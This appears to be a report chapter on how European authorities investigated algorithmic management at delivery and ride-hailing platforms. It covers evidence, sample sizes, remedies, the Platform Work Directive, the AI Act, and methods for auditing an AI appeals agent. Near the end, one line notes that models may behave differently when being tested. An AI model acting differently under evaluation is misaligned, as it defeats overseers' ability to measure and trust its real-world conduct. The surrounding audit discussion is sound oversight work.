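Foodinho's claim that couriers could refuse orders without penalty shows how these levels differ. In December 2022 the company wrote to the Garante that it never closed accounts over refusals, and that giving up an order affected neither a courier's score nor the orders available to them. But on its website it warned couriers that giving up orders often could reduce their earnings, because the algorithm might take time to find them another. The documents were enough to confirm that Foodinho had made both statements, but not to establish which was right.

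The menu in the live system showed that staff could select "Many reassignments" as a reason for closing an account, and the exported file showed that they had done so.

The next step would have been to compare couriers who refused many orders with similar couriers who refused few. If the first group lost more accounts or received fewer offers, refusals might be the reason, but there could be other causes. Wang (2026), in *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work*, similarly notes that when a freelancer stops getting bookings, the cause could be the ranking, falling demand, a change in the worker's profile or what customers want. Wang recommends records that link each change in ranking or eligibility to the date, the type of job and the work available at the time.

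An inspector could test whether refusing orders affects how many a courier is later offered by running a copy of the assignment software twice on the same orders and couriers, changing only one courier's history of refusals. If that courier got fewer orders in one run, the difference in refusals would be the reason. Nobody would lose work, because the test would use a copy.

An authority does not always need the higher levels. Documents and testimony were enough for the Bologna court. The Milan prosecutors needed the totals to be correct, but they did not need a controlled test to attribute the unrecognised delivery time to Glovo's caps, because the caps define which time counts.

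### Source code and tests

No published decision or account of these eight cases describes an authority reading the source code of a platform's ranking, assignment or pay software. The Garante examined a database query, but Foodinho's experts had written it for their own report. The only people who appear to have read any of Glovo's code are the outside researchers, who studied the courier app, and the company's own technical staff.

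Inspectors could have used source code to answer some of the open questions, such as whether the assignment software used the excellence score or whether the system could close an account without an operator. Code would have been less useful for determining the score's weights, which varied by city and were probably stored as settings, and it could not have shown which reasons staff chose from a menu.

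The authorities' own tests were small. The Garante's inspectors tried the links to a privacy notice and requested one value from a server. No authority is reported to have run a controlled test of how a platform treated workers.

In early 2023, the Garante may have missed an opportunity to compare couriers who had to pass a facial recognition check with couriers who worked without it. Foodinho was gradually restarting the checks after fixing a bug, so for several weeks they applied to only some couriers. They covered 3% of active couriers at the start of February, 18% on 20 February, 16% on 27 February and 33% on 13 March. Inspectors were in the company's office on 28 February and 1 March.

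Comparing these two groups could have shown how often the check wrongly blocked couriers and whether it reduced account renting. The comparison would have been reliable only if Foodinho had chosen the couriers at random. But Foodinho had restarted the check in particular cities, including Milan, so differences between cities could have distorted the result. Still, comparing couriers during the same weeks would have given better evidence than the earlier pause did.

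### How many workers a comparison needs

Foodinho closed 6,369 accounts in 2022, when 36,545 couriers made at least one delivery. The closures equal about 17% of that number, although some of the closed accounts may have belonged to people who made no deliveries that year. An inspector might suspect that the company closes foreign couriers' accounts more often, for example at a rate of 20% compared with 17% for Italians.

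Small samples often differ by three percentage points through chance alone. Researchers usually choose a sample large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power), while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. The number of workers needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% power. With rates of 17% and 20%:

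n = 7.84 × (0.1411 + 0.1600) / 0.0009 ≈ 2,600

The inspector would need data on about 5,200 couriers in total. The next table shows what differences an inspector could detect with smaller and larger datasets, assuming two groups of equal size and a rate of 17% in one of them.

| Dataset | Workers per group | Smallest difference likely to show |
|---|---|---|
| As many workers as in the Oxford study of Uber | 129 | 15 percentage points |
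| Glovo's riders in Milan, by the prosecutors' count | 1,000 | 5 points |
| The example above | 2,600 | 3 points |
| All Glovo couriers active in Italy in 2022 | 18,000 | 1 point |

Individual access requests rarely produce data on thousands of workers. Even with the help of a specialist organisation, the Oxford researchers had data from only 258 drivers. They could have missed a group whose accounts Uber closed one and a half times as often as everyone else's, because a driver usually loses an account only once. They could still measure pay well, because each driver contributed thousands of trips.

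Access to the whole dataset also helps when one group is small. An inspector who can compare foreign couriers with all other couriers in Italy needs about 1,450 foreign couriers to detect the same three-point difference.

Wang cites a 2026 survey by Eurofound and the European Labour Authority, in which 43% of 3,830 platform workers faced close monitoring, competitive incentives and limited freedom over their work. Although the sample was large, it was a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to reach, so the percentage may not hold for platform workers in general. A company's full records avoid this problem.

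Foreign couriers might lose more accounts because they work more hours and so have more chances to trigger a check. Comparing closures per thousand deliveries would help correct for this. An inspector who tests 20 cities separately at the 5% significance level should expect about one false alarm even if Glovo treats everyone equally. Some comparisons also need data that a platform may not have, such as union membership.

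Foodinho told couriers in a notice that it had found no risk of discrimination, because the score did not use characteristics such as sex, age or ethnic origin, even indirectly. The Garante replied that measures of delivery performance could disadvantage people because of their age, sex or health. The Garante's argument is sound, since a formula can treat groups differently even when group membership is not an input. Neither side tested its claim, although Glovo kept couriers' identity documents, which normally give at least age and nationality.

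### Would disclosure help people cheat?

Uber argued in Amsterdam that publishing a fraud limit would help people cheat, and EU law already accepts a version of that argument. Wang notes that EU rules require online marketplaces to explain the main factors they use to rank businesses, but let them withhold details that would help people manipulate the results. In July 2023, a Palermo court similarly held that Foodinho had to inform unions about its automated systems, except for parts protected as trade secrets.

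The risk of disclosing a rule depends on what the rule rewards or punishes. If couriers learn that working at busy times raises their score, more of them may do so, which is what Glovo wants. But someone who knows a fraud limit can stay just below it.

The Garante published a limit of this kind in its 2024 decision, which describes Foodinho's one-second check for booking bots. Anyone running a bot could now add a short pause to avoid the check. Foodinho could test whether this happened by looking for an unusual number of bookings just over a second apart after November 2024. There appears to be no public analysis of this, or of whether disclosure has increased fraud at any of these companies.

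As a compromise, Wang suggests that workers and regulators should see the reasons for significant decisions, while customers' information and commercially sensitive details stay private. Workers would then depend on the regulator for anything they can't see, so the regulator would have to test the confidential rule, not just receive it.

### Which remedies can anyone check?

A remedy is easier to enforce if someone outside the company can see whether it has complied.

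| Remedy | How to check compliance | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | Confirm payment | The software can stay the same |
| Notice to workers | Read it | It may not match what the software does |
| Deletion of data | Search databases, backups and suppliers' systems | It is hard to prove that no copy remains |
| Ban on a data use | Watch the app, if the use is visible | Uses on the company's servers need an inspection |
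| Order to test for errors and bias | Repeat the test on the same data | The company chooses the test |
| Daily penalty | Compare what the company disclosed with the order | Someone has to go back to court |
| Court-appointed administrator | Examine the company's records repeatedly | The administrator needs data and technical help |

Foodinho, Glovo's Italian subsidiary, was fined no more per rider in 2024 than in 2021, although it had repeated many of the same faults. GRC World Forums reports that the €2.6 million fine of 2021 concerned 19,000 riders, or about €137 each. The €5 million fine of 2024 concerned 36,545 riders, also about €137 each. The Garante does not set fines per rider, so the match is probably a coincidence.

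Notices are easy to read but take time to get right. The Garante examined the privacy notices that Foodinho supplied in December 2022, March 2023, July 2023 and February 2024, and found fault with all of them. It could not find the February 2024 notice on the company's website. In March 2024 a Turin court also found that Foodinho's separate notice on automated systems did not comply with Italian law. Better notices would have told couriers more about the score without changing how it worked.

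A ban on facial recognition is easier to monitor than a ban on penalising couriers for refusing orders, because any courier can see whether the app still asks for a selfie. The Garante also ordered Foodinho to show couriers an icon whenever GPS was active, which lets them notice tracking. Couriers cannot see whether the software penalises refusals, so enforcing that ban requires logs.

Deletion can leave workers without evidence, as in the Milan riders' lawsuit. Once Foodinho deleted its biometric data, a courier wrongly blocked by a failed face check would have lost the images needed to repeat the comparison. An authority could avoid this by letting affected couriers request a copy before the deletion, or by having a small sealed sample kept for testing.

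The orders to test algorithms could have changed the most. Deliveroo's order required it to verify its algorithms' results periodically, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. In 2024 the Garante told Foodinho to review, at least every six months, who in other countries could see Italian couriers' data, but it set no interval for testing the algorithms.

An order would be easier to check if it specified the outcome to measure, the groups to compare and the period to cover. The Garante could, for example, have told Foodinho to compare account closures per thousand deliveries by sex, age and nationality every six months, and to submit the results with the underlying data. Foodinho could still have disputed the cause of any difference, but the Garante could have repeated the calculation.

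Courts have also ordered broader changes. In November 2023 the Palermo court told Foodinho to adopt a plan to remove the effects of the discrimination it had found in the excellence score. A year later the Garante found that Foodinho was still using the score. The Garante did not say in its decision whether Foodinho had changed the score because of the plan, so the plan's effect is unclear.

Daily penalties put pressure on a company until it complies, but how much pressure depends on the amount. Uber's daily penalty in Amsterdam was €4,000, which it takes in about every six seconds. Although that was a large penalty for a dispute about two accounts, it was small for a company that wanted to keep its fraud checks secret.

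An administrator can follow changes as they happen, which none of the other remedies allows. But appointing one intrudes on a business much more than ordering tests does, and the remedy came from a criminal investigation into exploitation, so it would be hard to justify for most data protection breaches.

### Two years from visit to decision

The data protection authorities took about two to three years from their first visit to a decision.

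| Case | First visit | Formal allegations | Decision | Total | What had changed by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveroo, Garante | June 2019 | February 2020 | July 2021 | 25 months | Deliveroo had dropped the ranking |
| Glovo, Garante, first case | July 2019 | November 2020 | June 2021 | 23 months | Glovo had introduced facial recognition |
| Glovo, Garante, second case | December 2022 | October 2023 | November 2024 | 23 months | Glovo had removed the fixed rating and seven reasons for closing or blocking accounts |
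| Glovo, AEPD | February 2020 | Not compared | March 2023 | about 3 years | Not reported |

In all three Italian cases the company had changed its system before the decision. The first Glovo decision did not cover facial recognition, because Foodinho began testing it on 23 November 2020, two weeks after the Garante sent its allegations and more than six months before it ruled. The Garante did not ban the practice until four years after it began.

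Companies can correct some faults within weeks. In summer 2019 the inspectors found that staff at both Deliveroo and Foodinho could see riders in other countries. The 2021 Garante Privacy decision on Deliveroo records that, three weeks after the visit, the company said its Italian staff could no longer do this in its main order system. Foodinho reported a similar restriction in February 2024, more than four and a half years after the inspectors had seen the problem. Both dates rest on what the companies told the Garante.

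Some of the delay comes from giving companies time to defend themselves. Deliveroo submitted its defence almost four months after receiving the allegations, and Foodinho took four months in its first case and two in its second. These periods are only a small part of the total. In Foodinho's first case, the Garante took almost 16 months after the visit to make formal allegations.

Once they had the data, the Milan prosecutors worked much faster than the Garante. They used Glovo's June figures in an opinion within 12 days of receiving them, while the new pay system was still in use. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the prosecutors were arguing before a judge, whereas the Garante was deciding a case with many separate allegations. But the prosecutors also had a narrower question, which they could answer with two totals.

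The GDPR lets an authority temporarily ban a practice before reaching its final decision. The Garante reports no temporary ban in the second Glovo case. Foodinho restarted facial recognition less than two months after the first visit and had extended it nationwide by September 2023, while the investigation was still under way.

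## New inspection powers in the Platform Work Directive and the AI Act

In most of these cases, authorities relied on laws that only partly cover app-based work. Two newer EU laws deal with it more directly. *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, sets rules on employment status and algorithmic management, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. The AI Act, also from 2024, applies directly in every member state and covers AI systems, including some that manage workers.

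Most of the Directive's rules on algorithms protect self-employed couriers and drivers as well as employees. They also cover software that only supports a decision. In the Amsterdam drivers' case, the appeal court read the GDPR as letting Uber avoid explaining its fraud software if staff had properly reviewed the result. Under the Directive, a fraud signal that prompts a review supports the decision, so the drivers would have been entitled to an explanation even after a proper review.

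### Data that platforms may not use

Article 7 of the Directive bans platforms from collecting any personal data while someone is "not offering or performing platform work". The Garante had to apply the GDPR's general principles to Glovo's tracking of off-duty couriers. Under the new rule, a record of the app reading a courier's location at two in the morning would be most of the evidence an inspector needed, though the inspector would still have to check that the courier wasn't logged in and waiting for orders.

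Platforms also may not use data to predict whether workers will organise or take collective action, or to infer their health, ethnic origin or union membership. This ban would probably not have stopped Deliveroo's ranking, which did not predict or infer strikes, so discrimination law would still be the better tool against it.

The ban on biometric data is narrower than the Garante's order to Foodinho. It covers identifying a person by searching a database of many people. According to the recitals, which explain the reasons for the law, platforms may still compare a person's face with that person's own earlier data if other laws allow it, which is roughly what Glovo's selfie check did. The recitals also call reliable identity checks "key" to fighting rented accounts, which gives companies a better argument for such checks than Foodinho had.

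The Platform Work Directive's recitals say that platforms should not rely on workers' consent, because few workers can refuse without risking their work. This weakens the consent exception in Article 22 of the GDPR, but Glovo and Deliveroo had relied on the exception for contracts.

### What platforms must disclose

Under Article 9 of the Platform Work Directive, platforms must describe the main parameters of their automated systems, the relative importance of each, and how a worker's data or behaviour affects decisions. They must also give the grounds for blocking or closing accounts. Workers' representatives get this information before any change that affects working conditions, and authorities can ask for it at any time. A union would therefore not have to sue, as unions did in Bologna, to learn what a ranking measures.

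But a list of parameters is not enough to recalculate a score. Checking a Glovo courier's score in Florence also required the lowest and highest values in the city at the time. The Directive doesn't give workers' representatives a right to source code or logs. The platform also writes the description of its own system, so someone still has to compare that description with what the software does.

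Article 8 of the Platform Work Directive always requires platforms to carry out an impact assessment, so a note like Deliveroo's, concluding that none was necessary, would no longer be an excuse. Platforms must also ask workers for their views and give the assessment to workers' representatives.

Article 17 lets authorities and representatives ask for average weekly hours and average income. The Milan prosecutors' calculation shows why these averages are of limited use. The Directive does not define which hours count as worked, so a platform could supply a correct average that leaves out all waiting time. Authorities may request further details, and would need to ask separately for logged-in, delivery and recognised hours.

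The Directive also lets workers have the platform send their data, including ratings, directly to someone else. A study like the Oxford one could then receive files from Uber without each driver having to download and forward them, though it would still depend on volunteers.

### Human decisions and written reasons

Article 10 of the Platform Work Directive requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account. This is stricter than the GDPR, which allows automated decisions when they are necessary for a contract. The rule would apply to most of Foodinho's 53,861 account blocks in 2022.

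Complying need not take many staff. If an employee spent five minutes on each block, Foodinho would need about 4,500 hours of work a year, or fewer than three full-time staff. At twenty minutes each, it would need about 18,000 hours, or between ten and eleven staff. Five minutes may be plenty for an expired document but is probably too little for a disputed accusation of fraud. The Directive requires the people who oversee the systems to have the training and authority to overrule them, and protects these employees from dismissal for doing so. It sets no minimum for how thoroughly they must examine a case, so inspectors would still need figures on how often these employees overrule the software.

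Article 11 gives workers a written statement of reasons no later than the day a block or closure takes effect. They can also talk to a contact person and request a review, which the platform must answer within two weeks. The drivers in Amsterdam waited years and got less than this. The deadline for correcting decisions may cause trouble, however. If a decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of making it. Read literally, that deadline can pass before the reply to a request for review is due. A worker who asks on day 5 might not get an answer until day 19, although the correction was due by day 14.

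The article doesn't specify how precise the reasons must be when a platform wants to keep a fraud limit secret, so Uber could repeat its argument about the cancellation ratio. It also excludes self-employed people who count as "business users" under a 2019 EU regulation on online marketplaces. A human must still decide whether to close their accounts, but any right to an explanation comes from that regulation.

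Platforms must evaluate at least every two years how individual decisions affect workers, including whether workers are treated equally, and must involve workers' representatives in the evaluation. Authorities can request the results. The Garante's orders to test algorithms set no such interval, but under both the orders and the directive, the company chooses the method and does not have to hire an outside auditor or publish the data. Two years is also a long interval for software whose settings can change at any time.

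### Experts, evidence and regulators

Workers' representatives may choose an expert to help them examine a planned change to a system. If the platform has more than 250 workers in the country, it must pay the expert's costs, as long as they are proportionate. This could fund the kind of app testing that Reversing.works found too expensive for most unions.

Most of the couriers in these cases would not benefit yet, because only employees' representatives have the right to a paid expert. Article 15 gives representatives of self-employed workers several rights to information, but not this one. A platform with 36,000 freelance couriers and 100 employees could therefore refuse to pay for an expert until a court or inspector reclassified enough of the couriers as employees. Spain's works councils had a similar problem.

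Article 21 of the Directive lets courts and authorities order a platform to disclose any relevant evidence under its control. The judge in Bologna could have used such an order to demand Deliveroo's calculation. For confidential material, the article expressly gives this power only to courts, while the recitals mention authorities too. Platforms will probably use this difference to resist inspectors. An order can't recover deleted data, and the Directive has no general rule on how long platforms must keep records, so the problem in the Milan riders' lawsuit could happen again.

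Data protection authorities enforce Articles 7 to 11 as far as they concern personal data, with fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. They must share relevant findings, including material from inspections, with labour inspectors and other authorities. An inspectorate could therefore use data like the Garante's export of reasons for account closures without having to collect it again. The GDPR's cross-border procedures still apply, so companies can keep disputing which country's authority is responsible.

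The Directive also presumes that a worker is an employee if the facts show direction and control, unless the platform proves otherwise. The presumption starts on 2 December 2026 and does not automatically apply in tax, criminal or social security proceedings, such as Spain's demands for contributions and the criminal case in Milan. National law can extend it to those proceedings.

### Four countries on time

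Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to Haász (2026), who cites a survey by the news site EUobserver. About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the Directive. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli had counted only Estonia, Italy and Slovakia, and found that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft.

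Germany's upper house, the Bundesrat, had asked the government for a draft and suggested requiring food delivery platforms to employ their riders directly. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026), in *Employees without Employers*, support such a ban on subcontracted labour. The Directive allows subcontracting but requires countries to give a subcontractor's workers the same protection. Direct employment would simplify inspection, because one company would hold both the contracts and the app's records.

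Until a country puts the Directive into national law, its platform workers generally can't enforce it against a private company, though courts must interpret existing law in line with it where possible. The European Commission can take late governments to court. Simet and Bacciarelli note that Germany had to pay €34 million in 2025 for implementing a whistleblower directive late. Late laws may also be weak. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline*, reports unions' warnings that some governments plan to weaken existing labour law. Under the Directive, governments can't use it to justify reducing protection workers already have.

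### Italy's two decrees on algorithms and pay

Italy passed two relevant measures in 2026. The first was an emergency decree of 30 April, which parliament converted into law in June. According to Eurofound's *Italian Decree-Law No 62 of 30 April 2026* (2026), the decree presumes employment when a platform uses algorithms to control the assignment of tasks, pay or access to work. The platform can try to disprove that it is the worker's employer. It must also retain operational data and be open about how its algorithms affect workers.

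The decree's list of a platform's powers includes setting pay unilaterally. An Italian inspector can therefore treat a pay algorithm as evidence of employment, even before working out whether the pay is too low. The Directive has no matching list, according to a paper from a hearing at the Camera dei deputati (2026), the lower house of Italy's parliament.

The decree's official text in Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Testo coordinato con la legge di conversione 25 giugno 2026 n. 112* (2026) defines a fair wage by the total pay in national collective agreements between the most representative unions and employers' organisations. That total excludes discretionary and variable payments to individual workers. If a court applied the same approach to an employed rider, the platform probably could not count a bonus for working in the rain towards the minimum. Employers that pay less than the total lose access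 to the decree's financial incentives.

The article on fair wages does not define which minutes of a rider's day count as work, so it leaves the central problem of the Milan case unsolved. The duty to retain data could help riders more here than the wage rule, if the data includes the log-in hours Glovo said were unavailable.

*Decreto Primo Maggio sui rider*, by the union USB, argues that the decree focuses on workers who exchange accounts instead of the poverty that makes them easy to exploit, and that it changes little in practice. This criticism is stronger for the rules on accounts than for the presumption of employment, which the Milan prosecutors soon used in their request for contracts.

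The second measure, Legislative Decree 208/2026, transposes the Directive and has been in force since 2 December, according to Sky TG24's *Direttiva Rider, dalla subordinazione all’algoritmo* (2026). Weisz's *Lavoro su piattaforme digitali, decreto e subordinazione* (2026) reports that it widens the presumption of employment and bans dismissals decided by an algorithm. The July draft also covered self-employed workers and platforms based abroad (Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Lavoro*). The decree is only days old, so it is too early to know how inspectors will use it.

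### When software for managing workers is high-risk

The AI Act puts its strictest requirements for permitted uses on "high-risk" systems, which Annex III lists by purpose. Point 4 covers AI used to recruit people, make decisions about their working terms, promotion or dismissal, and monitor and evaluate them. It also covers AI that allocates tasks based on a person's behaviour or characteristics. All of these provisions apply to self-employed workers too.

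Article 6 of the AI Act exempts some systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate, for example, their performance or reliability. Most software that rates couriers does this.

But the software must first count as AI. The Act defines AI as a system that infers how to produce its outputs, and its recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules written by people. The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 also exclude some traditional optimisation methods. The guidelines aren't binding, so the classifications below are likely rather than certain.

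| Software | AI under the Act? | High-risk? | Covered by the Platform Work Directive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A score with weights chosen by staff, like Glovo's | Probably not | No, if it isn't AI | Yes |
| An optimiser that uses only distances and travel times | Doubtful | Probably not | Yes |
| A trained model that assigns orders using couriers' past behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A face check against the courier's own photo | Yes | Arguable, if failing it blocks the account | Yes |

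The rankings that inspectors understood best, Deliveroo's and Glovo's, would therefore probably fall outside the AI Act's high-risk rules. A platform that used machine learning to choose the weights would have a harder time arguing that its ranking falls outside them.

The EU also amended the AI Act's timetable in 2026, after the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus.

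| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses, including most emotion recognition at work |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | The same duties for models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for worker management, originally due on 2 August 2026 |

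Under Article 111 of the AI Act, a system already in use when the high-risk rules start to apply has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Platforms update their software constantly, but a company could argue that no single update was significant. To check this, an authority would need a history of the changes.

### What national authorities may demand

Each country appoints market surveillance authorities, which check products for safety and will do the same for high-risk AI. Italy chose its national cybersecurity agency. Under Article 74, the provider, usually the company that developed the system, must give the authority full access to the system's documentation and its training, validation and testing data, where relevant and necessary. The authority can access the data remotely.

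The authority can request source code only as a last resort. It must explain why it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and must first have exhausted tests and checks based on the documentation and data, or found them insufficient. A company could use these conditions to delay an inspection, but they also protect valuable code from inspection when a simple test would be enough.

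The Act's most useful addition for such cases may be its rule on logs. High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically, and both the provider and the company using the system must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If Glovo's assignment software had been subject to this rule, inspectors could have asked for records of individual orders, though the Act doesn't explicitly require logs to show every courier who was available. Six months is also short compared with the 23 months the Garante took to decide each Glovo case, so it would have to secure the logs at its first visit.

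Market surveillance law also lets authorities obtain samples under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them, and the AI Act lets them do this remotely. None of the inspectors in these cases is known to have used this power. In principle, an authority could test a courier app as Reversing.works did, without warning the company. It is less clear how the power applies to software that runs only on a platform's own servers.

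Article 77 of the AI Act lets bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities, obtain documentation that the Act requires. If the documentation isn't enough to tell whether someone's rights were violated, they can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test. For example, an equality body could ask for a test of whether a model offers fewer orders to couriers who have been ill.

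National authorities have not yet used these powers to enforce the high-risk rules against a delivery or ride-hailing platform, because those rules don't apply until December 2027.

### The Commission and general-purpose models

A general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, can perform many different tasks. Only the Commission, through its AI Office, enforces the Act's rules for companies that provide these models. The rules are stricter for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

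Article 91 lets the Commission request the documentation that the Act requires and any further information it needs to assess compliance. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model itself if that information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. It can request access through an application programming interface (API), which lets its software send inputs to the model and receive the outputs, or through other technical means, including source code. It can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

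Unlike a national authority, the Commission can ask for source code without first exhausting other tests, though it must give its reasons. Most of what a large language model does depends on billions of numerical parameters learned in training, so its source code would reveal only part of how it works. The Act does not name these parameters, so the Commission would have to seek access to them under "further appropriate technical means".

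If the Commission finds a problem, Article 93 lets it ask the provider to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access. The Commission does not appear to have announced a formal evaluation or fine under these powers by early December 2026, four months after they took effect.

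Both levels are involved when a platform builds a management tool on another company's model. A national authority inspects the tool, but the explanation for a bad decision may lie in the model. If the authority can't get the information it needs about the model, it can ask the AI Office, which must supply whatever information the Office considers relevant within 30 days. The inspectors who investigated Foodinho had no similar way to get information from the software developers in Barcelona.

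### Do the two laws overlap?

Companies have some reason to complain about duplication. A platform that uses a model to flag drivers for suspension might have to write an impact assessment under the GDPR, evaluate the model's decisions under the Directive, and keep technical documentation and logs under the AI Act. All three laws require some form of human involvement. In Italy, the Garante, the labour inspectorate and the cybersecurity agency could each ask about the same model and reach different conclusions.

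The opposing argument is that the laws regulate different things. The AI Act mainly requires providers to build and test a system properly, while the Directive governs how a platform treats the people it manages. A well-tested model can still be part of an unfair procedure for closing accounts. The AI Act also explicitly avoids one duplication, because its right to an explanation applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide one.

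The three laws require some of the same paperwork but mostly give inspectors different evidence. The Directive covers simple formulas and requires platforms to give each worker reasons for decisions, and the AI Act adds logs and access to training data. It would be reasonable to let a platform use one set of documents for all three laws, but dropping one of the laws would remove evidence that inspectors in the earlier cases lacked.

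### Can authorities use the powers?

The case for optimism is that authorities have already achieved a lot with modest means, such as one exported file in the second Glovo case and two monthly totals in Milan. The Directive also requires governments to provide training and technical expertise in algorithmic management, and its recitals call for adequately staffed authorities.

Social Europe's *EU pushes to reclassify platform workers* describes research on a delivery company that made superficial changes after Spain's Rider Law. Workers, unions and labour inspectors all knew about the problems, yet a year later the authorities had not enforced any penalties against the company.

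The duty to provide expertise is also limited. Under Article 6 of the Directive, it applies to finding platforms that misclassify their workers, but not to the data protection authorities' new task of enforcing the rules on algorithms. A lack of legal powers rarely held those authorities back. For example, the GDPR already let the Garante demand the data needed to recalculate a courier's score, but its decisions on Foodinho contain no record that it did so.

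## What inspecting a more capable AI system requires

An inspector with the right data can recalculate a Glovo courier's excellence score and get the same answer every time. Each weight can also be interpreted on its own. In Florence, one more point for contribution adds 0.45 to the total for any courier.

Training adjusts the billions of parameters in a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, until the model predicts text well. To write an answer, the software turns the text it has received into numbers and combines them with the parameters to calculate a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. It usually picks one at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The answer therefore depends on the version of the model, the instructions the company gave it, anything it looked up while answering, and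 chance.

An inspector with the model's parameters, the exact input and a record of the random choices could in principle reproduce an answer, although small differences in hardware can change it. But reproducing the answer would not explain it, because no single parameter stands for late deliveries and the effect of one sentence in the input depends on the text around it. Researchers can trace some of what happens inside a model, but they can't yet write out the rule it uses to decide cases.

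### An agent that decides appeals

Suppose a platform uses an AI agent to handle appeals from couriers whose accounts the platform has closed. An agent is a model connected to software that lets it look things up and take actions. This one reads the courier's message, searches the platform's records and recommends whether to reopen the account. An employee approves each rejection, because the Platform Work Directive requires a human to make the decision.

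One courier lost her account because it was active in Bologna and in Modena ten minutes apart, which suggested that she had rented it out. She writes that she had bought a new phone that day and left the old one, still logged in, at a repair shop in Modena. The agent checks the device database for a new phone registration, but the database is overloaded and returns nothing. The agent treats the empty reply as proof that there was no new phone and recommends rejection, and the employee approves the recommendation 11 seconds later.

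The courier's letter says only that the records did not support her explanation. Neither the letter nor the model's parameters would show an inspector what went wrong, but the log of the database request would show it immediately. An inspector would need the platform to preserve several kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What an inspector could check with it |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Whether a later test uses the same model, and whether an update changed the results |
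| Prompts, including the platform's standing instructions | Whether the platform told the agent to be strict, or to consider refused orders |
| The appeal and its attachments | Whether the agent received everything the courier sent |
| Tool calls, meaning each request to other software and the reply | Whether the agent saw the right records |
| The agent's recommendation and any reasoning it wrote | Whether it misread the evidence |
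| What the employee saw, decided and changed, with times | Whether the human review was meaningful |

Many models write out a chain of thought, working through the problem before they answer. This text can reveal a mistake like the one about the phone, but it isn't always an accurate account of what led to the answer.

The model version may be the hardest item to keep. A platform that rents a model from another company usually has no copy of it, and the supplier may withdraw that version within a year or two. The Garante took 23 months to decide each Glovo case. By then, an inspector could have a complete log of the courier's appeal but no model to rerun it on, unless the authority had ordered the supplier to keep a copy.

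### Running the same appeal 200 times

With the model and the log, an inspector can repeat the decision. Suppose the agent rejects the courier's appeal in 140 of 200 runs, which puts the rejection rate at about 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 64% to 76%. Another courier with an identical appeal would have had roughly a three in ten chance of getting the account back, so chance partly determined the outcome. The platform could remove the randomness by making the model always choose the most probable word. The agent would then answer more consistently, but the case would be just as close, and an inspector could no longer see that by repeating the decision.

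Repeated runs also allow a controlled test, which no authority carried out in the gig cases. The inspector changes one detail, such as adding that the courier took part in a strike that week, and compares the rejection rates. If the true rates are 70% and 80%, the inspector needs about 290 runs of each version to detect the difference, according to the sample-size formula used earlier for account closures. These runs might take an afternoon. Uber's reviewers in Krakow would have been harder to test this way, because a person who has read a case once will recognise it the second time.

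But 290 runs of one appeal show only how the agent treats that appeal. To find out whether it disadvantages strikers in general, the inspector would need to add the same detail to several hundred different appeals. Real appeals would be best, because invented ones tend to be better written and less confusing than what couriers send.

### How many tests without a failure?

An inspector may also want to know how often the agent makes a serious mistake, such as closing the account of someone whom the evidence clears. If the agent makes no such mistake in n tests, the failure rate is probably low, and a calculation called the rule of three shows how low. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

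(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The last column below applies each rate to 53,861 cases, the number of blocks Foodinho recorded in 2022.

| Tests without a failure | Failure rate is probably below | Wrong decisions in 53,861 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | up to 539 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | up to 54 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | up to 5 |

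One failure in 30,000 tests raises the bound on the failure rate from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 6,300. To get back to 1 in 10,000, the inspector would need about 47,000 tests in total, with no further failures.

Checking the answers from 30,000 tests takes much more work than running the tests. If a person needs five minutes to decide whether each answer was right, the checking takes 2,500 hours, or about a year and a half of one employee's time. A second model could do most of the checking, but someone would then have to test that model.

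The rule also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Running 100 appeals 300 times each produces 30,000 results but covers only 100 situations. Couriers who share tips about which wording gets an account reopened will find weaknesses faster than random tests do. Models may also act differently when they are being tested, so the failure rate in real use could be higher than the bound.

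### What each kind of access adds

An inspector can run all the repeated tests described so far with black-box access, which means sending inputs and seeing outputs. Most outside audits of leading models worked this way when Casper, Ezell and colleagues published *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* in 2024. They argued that auditors also need white-box access to a model's inner workings and what they called outside-the-box access to information about how the company built and used the model.

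*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the same categories for audits of the most capable models, with gray-box access as an intermediate level. White-box access includes gray-box access, which includes black-box access. Outside-the-box access is separate.
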